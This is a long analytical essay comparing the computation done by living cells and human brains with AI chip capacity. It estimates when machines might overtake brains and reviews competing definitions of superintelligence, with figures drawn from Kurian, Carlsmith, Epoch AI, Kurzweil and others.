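*Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment behind Kurian's estimate. The researchers used pig-brain tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules. They shone ultraviolet light on solutions of free tryptophan, tubulin in its basic paired form, and complete microtubules about two thousandths of a millimetre long. Then they measured how many photons each solution emitted for each photon it absorbed.

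Free tryptophan re-emitted 12.4% of the photons it absorbed. After an adjustment for light absorbed by other amino acids, the figure was 10.6% for tubulin pairs and between 15.7% and 19.5% for microtubules. The microtubule figure is a range because the solution also scatters light, and the lower end isn't corrected for this. Even the lower end is well above the figure for tubulin pairs, so the increase doesn't depend on the correction. The increase fits the group's computer model, in which larger networks of tryptophan emit light more efficiently.

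The experiment measured brightness and did not test whether the fibres carry out logical steps. Babcock and colleagues suggest their results could point to new ways for cells to send signals. They also say the connection between cell metabolism, the very faint light cells emit and the behaviour of tryptophan networks is "far from clear".

*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (Echternach, 2026) calls for more research on quantum effects in microtubules, but says it is still untested whether the fluorescence definitely shows superradiance. According to Echternach, two reviews published in 2026 leave open whether classical physics could explain the measurements. Calculations of how long a delicate quantum state would last in a microtubule range from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and Echternach's main proposal is to measure it directly.

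Even if the effect is real, it may not be computation. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) models how an excitation spreads from one tryptophan molecule to others and treats this as a flow of information. In that sense, heat moving along a spoon is also a flow of information. People who think that every physical process computes would count both as computation, but on Piccinini's account, the fibre computes only if computing is its function.

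The best evidence Echternach cites for such a function concerns the movement of *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism that coordinates its gait through a network of microtubule fibres. A drug that breaks up microtubules abolished this coordination, while one that stabilises them improved it. So the organism seems to use microtubules to control its movement, but the fibres could do this by pushing and pulling, without any ultraviolet light.

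Published criticism of Kurian's estimate is scarce. The main reply is *Natural Intelligence*, which tried to verify the estimate and got very different numbers. However, it misdescribes the estimate. It says that Kurian's lower bound on life's total, 10⁴⁰ operations, comes from counting superradiant photons, and that the upper bound, 10⁶⁰, assumes that organisms devote all the energy in their mass to computing.

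Kurian's lower figure comes from ordinary nerve impulses in animals, and the higher one from superradiance. A bound actually based on the mass of living things would be far larger. Their carbon alone has about 5 × 10³¹ joules of mass energy, which would allow roughly 10⁸² operations over the Earth's history at the quantum speed limit.

### How close cells come to the minimum energy

Cells can perform many operations on a limited energy supply because each one uses little energy. Kempes and colleagues calculated the least energy that any physical process would need to string amino acids together in a set order, as a ribosome does. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so each choice reduces the number of possibilities by a factor of 20. This requires at least *kT* ln 20 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature, or about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A real ribosome uses four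 molecules of ATP per amino acid, which supply 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, 26 times the minimum.

Copying DNA is less efficient. The minimum energy per letter is lower because there are only four possible letters, but the cell uses 12 molecules of ATP per letter, 165 times the minimum. Synapses are even less efficient, using 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the Landauer limit according to an earlier estimate that the paper cites.

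These ratios are for single steps, and whole cells are less efficient. The smallest bacteria use so much of their energy replacing damaged proteins that each useful amino acid takes over ten times as much energy as in the largest bacteria. The factor of 26 may overstate how far ribosomes are from the true minimum, because the calculation leaves out the work of gathering loose amino acids from all over the cell.

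Kempes and colleagues cite a figure of 5.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit operation for the best supercomputers of the time. They describe this as about five orders of magnitude worse than a ribosome and seven worse than the Landauer limit, but their own numbers give gaps of about six and eight orders of magnitude.

Much of this difference comes from the choice of unit. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at full speed it uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 8-bit operation, close to the supercomputer figure. If each operation takes about 7,000 transistor switches, as estimated earlier, one switch uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. That is around 150 times the energy needed to add an amino acid to a protein, compared with about a million times for a whole operation.

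### The gap between cells and machines

*Natural Intelligence* compares 10³³ to 10³⁵ bio-ops a second for life with 10²⁰ to 10²² operations a second for all the world's computers, which puts life ahead by a factor of 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵. But the two figures count units of very different sizes. A bio-op can be as small as the breaking of one hydrogen bond, while the computer figure is roughly a count of processor instructions, each of which takes many transistor switches.

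A fairer method is to divide the power machines use by the energy of one event, as the paper does for life. The world's computing uses about 10¹¹ watts, according to the paper's notes. At 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules a switch, that would be about 2 × 10²⁷ switches a second. The number is probably too high, since older chips use more energy per switch and some of the power goes to memory and cooling. It is about seven times the earlier figure for AI chips alone, which seems plausible given how many phones, laptops and ordinary servers there are.

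The size of life's lead over these 2 × 10²⁷ switches depends on which events count:

| What counts in living things | Events per second | Life's lead over machines |
|---|---|---|
| All bio-ops | 10³³ to 10³⁵ | 500,000 to 50 million times |
| Bio-ops, with only 1% to 10% of the energy going into them | 6 × 10³⁰ to 6 × 10³³ | 3,000 to 3 million times |
| Amino acids added to proteins | 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 times |
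| Letters of DNA copied | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 100 times |

Part of life's lead in the first row comes from capturing 1,000 to 10,000 times as much power as the world's computers use. The rest comes from using less energy per event. A bio-op uses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, which is 300 to 3,000 times less than a transistor switch uses.

One could instead keep counting instructions for machines and compare them with something equally complex in cells, perhaps finished proteins. An average protein has about 325 amino acids, so cells finish about 6 × 10²⁷ proteins a second on the slow-growth estimate. This is between about 600,000 and 60 million times the number of instructions, close to life's lead in the first row. But there is no strong reason to equate a protein with an instruction, and counting whole cell divisions instead would give a far smaller number for life.

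None of these ratios measures how much useful work cells or machines do. The event count is still relevant to the prediction, because anyone who includes ordinary cells in the world's computation needs some way to count what those cells do. By the versions of the count in the table, machines have not yet overtaken living things.

### Kurian's crossover dates

Kurian also estimates how long it will take machines to perform as many operations as life has in the Earth's entire history. The paper calls this the "time to singularity", though it doesn't mean the time until machines become more intelligent than people.

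For ordinary computers, Kurian starts with ten billion machines that each do 10¹⁸ operations a second for 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. The total is 10³⁶ operations, which the paper treats as the output of the past two years and describes as an overestimate. It then assumes, following Moore's law, that each two-year period's output is double that of the one before. Going from 10³⁶ to 10⁶⁰ takes about 80 doublings, or 160 years.

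The starting point is far too high. It implies 10²⁸ operations a second, while the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do only about 4 × 10²² even at their peak. Each factor of ten in the starting point moves the date by nearly seven years, so correcting it would alone delay the date by more than 30 years.

A larger effect comes from comparing the recent output of machines with everything that life has ever done. Machines would overtake life's current rate much sooner. With Kurian's starting point and two-year doubling, the dates for different estimates of life's computation are:

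| Estimate for life | Years to match life's whole history | Years to match life's current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve impulses in animals only | About 40 | Already passed |
| Bio-ops | 93 to 106 | 33 to 47 |
| Superradiant fibres | 160 | About 90 |

The first row uses Kurian's alternative estimate, which counts nerve impulses at up to 1,000 a second per neuron and comes to about 10²⁵ operations a second for all animals. Over the Earth's history, that rate would give more than 10⁴² operations, although the paper gives 10⁴⁰. The bio-op row compares bond changes with processor instructions, which are not equivalent units, and its dates would be earlier if it counted transistor switches instead.

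Eighty doublings would also require an enormous amount of energy. Even at the Landauer limit, performing 10⁶⁰ operations in two years would take about 100,000 times the Sun's total power output, unless nearly all the steps were reversible.

Kurian estimates that quantum computers would reach the crossover in only 14 years. The calculation starts with 10,000 machines doing 10¹² operations a second, for a total of 10²⁴ operations in the first period. Growth then follows Neven's law, under which the exponent doubles every two years, so the starting output is multiplied by 4, then 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The 14 years would begin only once quantum computers had effective error correction and a clear advantage over ordinary ones. Kurian supposes that this will take less than 20 years, which would put the crossover within about three decades.

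Under Neven's law, the machines' output would have to rise from about 10⁴² operations to 10⁶⁰ in the final two years. No factory could expand the hardware by a factor of 10¹⁸ in that time. Kurian applies the law to the number of steps a quantum computer performs, but it describes how much ordinary computation it would take to match a quantum computer, and that amount can grow much faster than the number of steps.

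By the same formula, quantum computers would match the computation of the whole observable universe after 17 years. This can't happen, because the computers would be part of the universe. Kurian accepts that real machines will not reach these idealised limits.

Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, based their date on a different quantity, the information sent between cells and between machines. They considered 7 × 10²⁹ bacteria and similar cells living in biofilms, which are dense layers of microbes. Each cell spends about 0.4% of its time communicating, and during that time it sends perhaps one bit every 10,000 seconds to each of about six neighbours. Multiplying these figures gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits a second.

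Internet traffic was 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits a second in 2017 and was growing by 26% a year. If that growth continued, traffic would overtake communication among microbes around 2113. Lingam and colleagues stress that the growth may not last that long, and that how long and how fast cells communicate are both poorly known. Their method may also understate how much machines communicate, because it counts internet traffic but leaves out the data that neighbouring chips in a data centre pass to each other. That data is probably the closest equivalent to bacteria signalling to the cells next to them.

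## When machines would overtake brains

Machines could overtake brains in total computation within a decade, although living things are still well ahead if every cell counts as computing. By the most widely used estimate, all human brains together perform the equivalent of about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. This is 200 times the capacity of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but that capacity has been more than doubling every year.

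### How fast is a brain?

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so a brain's figure in FLOP/s is the speed a computer would need to match the brain at the same tasks. The most thorough attempt to estimate this is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might match people.

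His main method builds the figure up from the brain's parts. Neurons send each other brief electrical impulses across junctions called synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an impulse reaches each of them between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. Modelling what one impulse does at one synapse might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low values together, and then the high ones, gives the range:

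*10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s* and *10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s*

Carlsmith argues that learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling would not raise this much.

He used three other methods as checks. One takes the FLOP/s of software that can already do the job of one part of the brain fairly well, such as recognising objects, and scales it up to the whole brain. Another uses the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at the Landauer limit is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so if every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The last compares the amount of information neurons pass to each other with the amount passed within computers whose speed is known.

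Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

The figure could be too low if synapses and neurons do more than the simple model assumes. For example, the branches that carry signals into a neuron may process those signals before they reach the cell body. The figure could also be too high, because a program doesn't have to do a task the way the brain does, and much of what a neuron does may only keep it alive or make up for unreliable parts. Nobody has settled this by building a working model of a human brain.

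Other writers choose different central values. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which compares the world's computing hardware with human brains, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain and says this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It treats events at synapses as floating-point operations, then adjusts for evidence that neurons use about 95% of their energy for communication.

Kurian measures brains differently, by counting nerve impulses, and estimates about 10²⁵ a second for all animals. At up to 1,000 impulses a second per neuron, that implies about 10²² neurons in the world, over ten times as many as humans have. But 1,000 is a maximum rate. Carlsmith's range assumes an average of at most one impulse a second per neuron, which would lower the total to 10²² impulses a second.

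But each impulse reaches thousands of synapses, so counting it as one operation leaves out most of the computation that Carlsmith includes. His central estimate comes to about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. If the same figure held for all animals, their brains would together do the equivalent of about 10²⁶ FLOP/s, roughly 12 times the human total. The figure may not hold, since most of those neurons belong to small animals whose nervous systems work differently from ours.

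### How Epoch AI counts the chips

The 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 is an estimate, because chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware and splits it among chip models using remarks in its earnings reports. It then divides each model's revenue by that model's average price. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from this hardware was $102.3 billion. If 80% came from the H100 and the similar H200, at about $28,000 each, Nvidia sold nearly three million of them.

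Sales totals from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's method. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next, called Blackwell, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

The estimates for other companies are less certain. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's revenue and a model of what each chip costs to make. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's chips by 36%. Two months later it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. Errors of this size matter little here, because if the world total were 50% too high, the crossover with brains would come about five months later than estimated, assuming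 the recent rate of growth.

Growth is harder to estimate. Epoch AI has estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It describes this as growth in total capacity, but fits the trend to the capacity sold in each quarter. When growth is steady, the difference doesn't matter because both grow at the same rate.

However, growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when AI companies rushed to buy H100s, and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The total stock still tripled in 2025, because there were so few chips from earlier years.

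There are signs that growth has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not appeared in its recorded sales by July 2026. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's quarterly shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents. This is a tenth of the total that the world's chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

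Epoch AI's latest full total of AI computing capacity is for the end of 2025. If 2.5 times as much capacity is added in 2026 as in 2025, the total will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents, or 10²³ FLOP/s, by the end of 2026.

### The crossover with human brains

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Matching that would take four billion H100-equivalents, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or one for every two people. The time until the stock reaches that level is

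*t = ln(B/C) / ln(g)*

where B is the total for brains, C is the capacity of the chips today, and g is the factor by which the stock grows each year. With B/C at 200 and g at 3.3, t is 4.4 years, counted from the end of 2025. The dates for other values are:

| FLOP/s per brain | All human brains | Growth of 3.3 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | Mid-2026 | Late 2026 | Late 2027 |
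| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | Mid-2030 | Late 2031 | Early 2039 |
| 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | Mid-2032 | Early 2034 | Late 2044 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | Early 2034 | Late 2036 | Mid-2050 |

On the lowest estimate for the brain, AI chips have probably overtaken humanity already. On the central one, they would do so in the early 2030s if growth continued at its recent pace. The slowest column is roughly what would happen if the world stopped increasing its yearly spending on AI chips, because the performance that a dollar buys has been rising by about 49% a year. (Adding up each year's sales separately brings the central date forward to about 2037, since new chips would still outweigh old ones for the first few years.)

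The dates depend more on how fast computing power grows than on how much computation a brain does. If the stock of computing power grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, a tenfold error in the brain figure moves the date by less than two years, and Carlsmith's whole range of brain estimates moves it by less than eight years. If the stock grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same range moves the date by more than 22 years.

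Fast growth would be very expensive. Epoch AI's figures for spending on AI chips add up to about $196 billion in 2025. If capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year while performance per dollar grows 49% a year, spending has to rise by two-thirds every year and would exceed $4 trillion in 2031. The large cloud companies have already quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that this spending was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year, after which they would need to draw on savings or raise outside money. Running four billion H100s would also take nearly three trillion watts, most of what the world's power stations produce, so the crossover depends on more efficient chips as well as more of them.

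AI 2027 forecast slower growth. In 2025 it projected that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. At that rate, the central crossover would come in mid-2032. The forecast implied a stock of about 18 million at the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure, so it has been a little too low so far.

The table compares chips at their theoretical peak with brains at work. If only 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, at 30% of their peak, they were performing about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This would delay the crossover by about two years at the recent growth rate. But the 20 million figure leaves out phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

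*Natural Intelligence* does include those machines, but its total is lower than the figure for AI chips alone, partly because it assumes only 10¹⁰ operations a second per watt, while an H100 can do nearly 300 times as many per watt.

Sam Altman has suggested that data centres could hold more than half of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. If intellectual capacity means FLOP/s, AI chips would need to match all human brains combined by then. If their total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, they would have about 6 × 10²³ FLOP/s, which is enough only if matching one brain takes less than about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That threshold is within Carlsmith's range but well below his central estimate. Altman may have meant something else by capacity, such as the amount of useful thinking done.

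### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by a research project that studies AI forecasts, sets out the steps. He put all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second by the early 2030s, and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computation by 2030. The world would then add between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ calculations a second of new capacity every year, at least as much as all human brains. (The two inputs multiply to 10²⁶, the bottom of this range.)

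Kurzweil's forecast of spending on all kinds of computation looks good, and may prove too low. Buyers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. At the 2025 rate of growth, spending on these chips alone would pass a trillion dollars a year in about 2029.

Kurzweil was much too optimistic about how much computation $1,000 would buy. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second, a measure that multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Dividing by eight gives about 1.75 × 10¹¹ 8-bit operations a second per dollar, or 1.75 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. Kurzweil's figure for the early 2030s is nearly 600 times higher. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, chips will not reach it until about 2041. Google's TPU v6e, the best value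 on the market, still falls short by a factor of more than 200, even when priced at only what Google pays its suppliers. Kurzweil also expected progress to speed up, and his figures imply that performance per dollar would rise roughly fourfold every year between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s.

The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 2.7 × 10²² FLOP/s. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold each year, they will reach the 10²⁶ that Kurzweil predicted in about 2034, only a few years later than he expected. But a dollar buys much less computation than he expected, so this would take about $20 trillion a year rather than his $1 trillion.

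A lower estimate of the brain's computation offsets much of the shortfall. Kurzweil's 10²⁶ is about 12 times the total for all human brains under Carlsmith's central estimate. If buyers spent a trillion dollars a year on chips and prices followed their current trend, the chips bought in 2031 would provide about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. That is a fiftieth of what Kurzweil forecast, but a quarter of the brain total based on Carlsmith's estimate.

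AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil compared all living brains with the hardware made in a single year, when he should have used all existing hardware. This makes machines look slower to catch up than they are, though the effect is small if computers last only a few years, as AI Impacts assumes. The date of the "singularity" is a weaker part of the argument. Kurzweil placed this moment of profound change in about 2045, when he expected a year's new hardware to have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. AI Impacts finds no clear reason why the change would require a billion times as much.

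### Scenarios for 2050

Shiller looked further ahead to estimate how many digital minds the world could run. His scenarios for the combined computing power of AI chips in 2050 range from 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s, and he uses 2 × 10²⁵ as an example. On Carlsmith's central figure, the example is two and a half times the computation of all human brains, and the highest scenario is nearly 400 times that of all human brains. If each brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, machines would be ahead only at the top of the range.

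The lowest scenario already looks too pessimistic, because the stock should reach 10²³ FLOP/s around the end of 2026. For the world to have less than this in 2050, companies would have to stop replacing chips that wear out. Shiller's example requires growth of only about 30% a year from the end of 2025. At the recent pace, the stock would pass the example's level in 2032, so the example allows for growth to slow sharply within a few years. Shiller warns that projections become much less certain after 2030, and that AI as capable as people could invalidate all of them.

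### What equal FLOP/s leaves open

If the central estimate is right, an H100 running at full speed does as much computation as two human brains. Yet one H100 can't do the work of two people, partly because it has too little memory. The chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that a brain holds about 10¹⁵ bytes, or roughly one byte per synapse if the number of synapses is at the high end of estimates. It would take more than 12,000 H100s to hold that much.

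Measured this way, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equal to around 1,600 brains, compared with 40 million when measured in FLOP/s. The figure for the brain is rough. The comparison leaves out disks, which hold far more data than chips do, because a chip has to load data into its fast memory before it can work on it. Epoch AI warns that chips with the same peak speed can differ in how much data they hold and how fast they move it, so the H100-equivalent is most accurate for training and less so for other uses.

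Software matters at least as much as hardware. Carlsmith's estimate is for a computer running the right program, which people may not know how to write. Kurzweil also called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the detail of brain scans was doubling every year. AI Impacts objects that he never showed this understanding would arrive as soon as the hardware. Developers have since made their most capable systems mainly by training them on text and other data, with little help from brain scans.

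Brains and machines also differ in how much computation they use to learn. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. xAI used about 500 times as much to train Grok 4. With the same methods, hardware that ran at the brain's speed would take about 16,000 years to train a similar model. The comparison is unfair to the machine in one way, because a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years.

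Once a model exists, the balance can tip the other way. In Shiller's example, one second of a digital mind's experience takes 10¹⁸ FLOP, a thousand times Carlsmith's figure for a brain. If digital minds had 0.1% of Shiller's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, about 20,000 of them could run at once. He also describes an optimistic scenario in which digital minds have the same share but each needs only as much as Llama 2 7B, a small language model. In that scenario, about 280 billion could run in 2050. Some of the difference comes from assuming more hardware, but most of it comes from what he counts as a mind.

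## What would count as superintelligent

A superintelligent system is usually defined as one that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. This definition leaves open how large the lead must be, whether the humans can work in groups and use tools, and whether the system can be a group of AIs. Depending on the answers, thousands of AI agents working together may already be superintelligent at some problems, or no system may ever qualify.

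### Surpassing every person

Good's ultraintelligent machine must be far better than any individual at every intellectual activity, so a machine that wrote worse jokes than the best comedian would not qualify, whatever else it could do. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) treats this ability as a separate requirement and reserves the term "ultraintelligence" for AI that can improve its own architecture.

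Bostrom's definition is a little looser, since it requires greatly outperforming humans in virtually all domains of interest. He also describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system, including human organisations. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, somewhat as people are smarter than other animals.

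Chalmers defines AI+ as AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as AI that is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. A machine slightly better than the best person at everything would be AI+, but it wouldn't meet Good's definition, which requires it to be far better.

### A score for any agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, someone tosses two coins repeatedly, and the agent wins a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one is best if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change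 its guess.

The agent's score adds up its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 100-bit one about 10⁻³⁰.

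Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher.

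The formula is less helpful for identifying a superintelligent system. It doesn't set a threshold score for superintelligence, and nobody can calculate the scores exactly because no program can compute K for every environment. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the maximum score, but he can't rule it out.

The ranking can also change with the programming language used to measure complexity. For this reason, Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score. The tasks people would want a superintelligence for, such as running a company or curing a disease, surely take far more than 100 bits to describe. Other papers, including *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*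 (2025), reject the preference for simplicity itself.

### Levels and percentages

More recent definitions divide general AI into grades. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, summarises a scale from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that uses percentiles of human performance. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues also separate narrow from general systems, and count a system as superintelligent only if it is both general and superhuman.

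Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees. They propose five levels, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists. A system at the fourth level can handle most areas of human thought, and one at the fifth can handle all of them.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching a highly proficient, well-educated adult in ten abilities, including reasoning, vision and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both are now old models. The scale ends at 100%, the level of such an adult, so it can't measure how far a system is above people. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories.

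Other definitions compare AI with groups of people. The top level of *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a system to beat teams of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin, for example two standard errors. But the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so with 10,000 tasks in a family, a system could pass with an average lead of 0.02 standard deviations. Few people would consider a system with that lead far ahead of the experts.

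*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) compares AI with every possible company staffed only by humans, but it measures each company by the average abilities of its staff. An average is never higher than the highest score in it, so any machine that beats each person at each ability, including coordination, also beats every company by this measure.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) sets a much higher standard, based on what groups achieve. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It must also work at least about ten times faster than they do, and do both on virtually every kind of task.

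### Narrow skill, consciousness and agency

All these definitions of superintelligence require breadth. If one superhuman skill were enough, a pocket calculator would qualify for its arithmetic, and machines would have been doing superintelligent computation since the 1940s. The table of levels in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) classifies Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

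*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that specialised systems are a better goal for the field, partly because human intelligence isn't fully general. That is a reasonable view about what to build, but a specialised system such as a chess program still wouldn't count as superintelligent.

None of the definitions requires consciousness. Legg and Hutter put no limits on how an agent works inside, and Morris and colleagues also judge systems by their performance. Two systems with the same abilities would therefore contribute equally to superintelligent computation, even if only one were conscious. Consciousness may still matter a great deal for how people should treat AI systems and for counts of digital minds such as Shiller's.

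Agency, the capacity to pursue goals with some independence, is harder to separate from intelligence. Legg and Hutter include goals in their measure, but the environment supplies these through rewards, so an agent can score highly without choosing its own. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes the potential to set its own goals in its definition of a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues omit autonomous agency from their definition of AGI, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises that definition for leaving unclear whether a system that performs well only when prompted would qualify.

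A system that answers any question better than the best team of experts, but does nothing between questions, could be superintelligent by Bostrom's general definition. It would not be if superintelligence required self-chosen goals. It seems better to leave agency out of the definition when forecasting computation, because a system that waits for instructions can use as many chips as one that doesn't.

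### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that have carried million-dollar prizes since 2000. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

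On this one problem, the agents come close to the standard that Genewein and colleagues set. They worked for 88 hours, about a thousandth of ten years, and put in 880,000 hours in total. Ten thousand experts working normal hours for ten years would put in about 200 million. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem in the 26 years since the prize began, though they had never worked on it as a coordinated group of 10,000.

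The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied some of the central ideas, and the result is weaker evidence of what the agents can do alone.

Even if the agents did everything themselves, they were not a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a proof in one field doesn't establish breadth. Adding more agents might not have helped in other fields. Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals are involved in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much copies of one model gain by working together.

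### Brilliant at proofs, unreliable with pictures

AI models can make progress on a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes, but they still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 of these questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to about 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

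Small error rates would explain much of that fall. A person or machine that is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The questions also aren't a fair sample of everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries.

Inconsistency can't explain the gap between people and models on a harder visual test. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, published in July 2026, three people averaged 96.1% on 85 questions involving tasks like counting faces and connected shapes. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models may do better, but a system with a weakness like this would not meet Good's definition, which allows no exceptions.

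Under looser definitions, whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on how many such weaknesses "nearly every task" permits. People will probably keep finding new ones. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. A definition that allowed no such failures could therefore exclude every system indefinitely.

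### An ordinary mind at high speed

Suppose someone copied an average person's brain into software and ran it a thousand times faster than the original. The copy could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Bostrom would count it as a speed superintelligence if the speed-up was large enough. It would not be a quality superintelligence, because the original person could eventually have come up with any idea the copy did.

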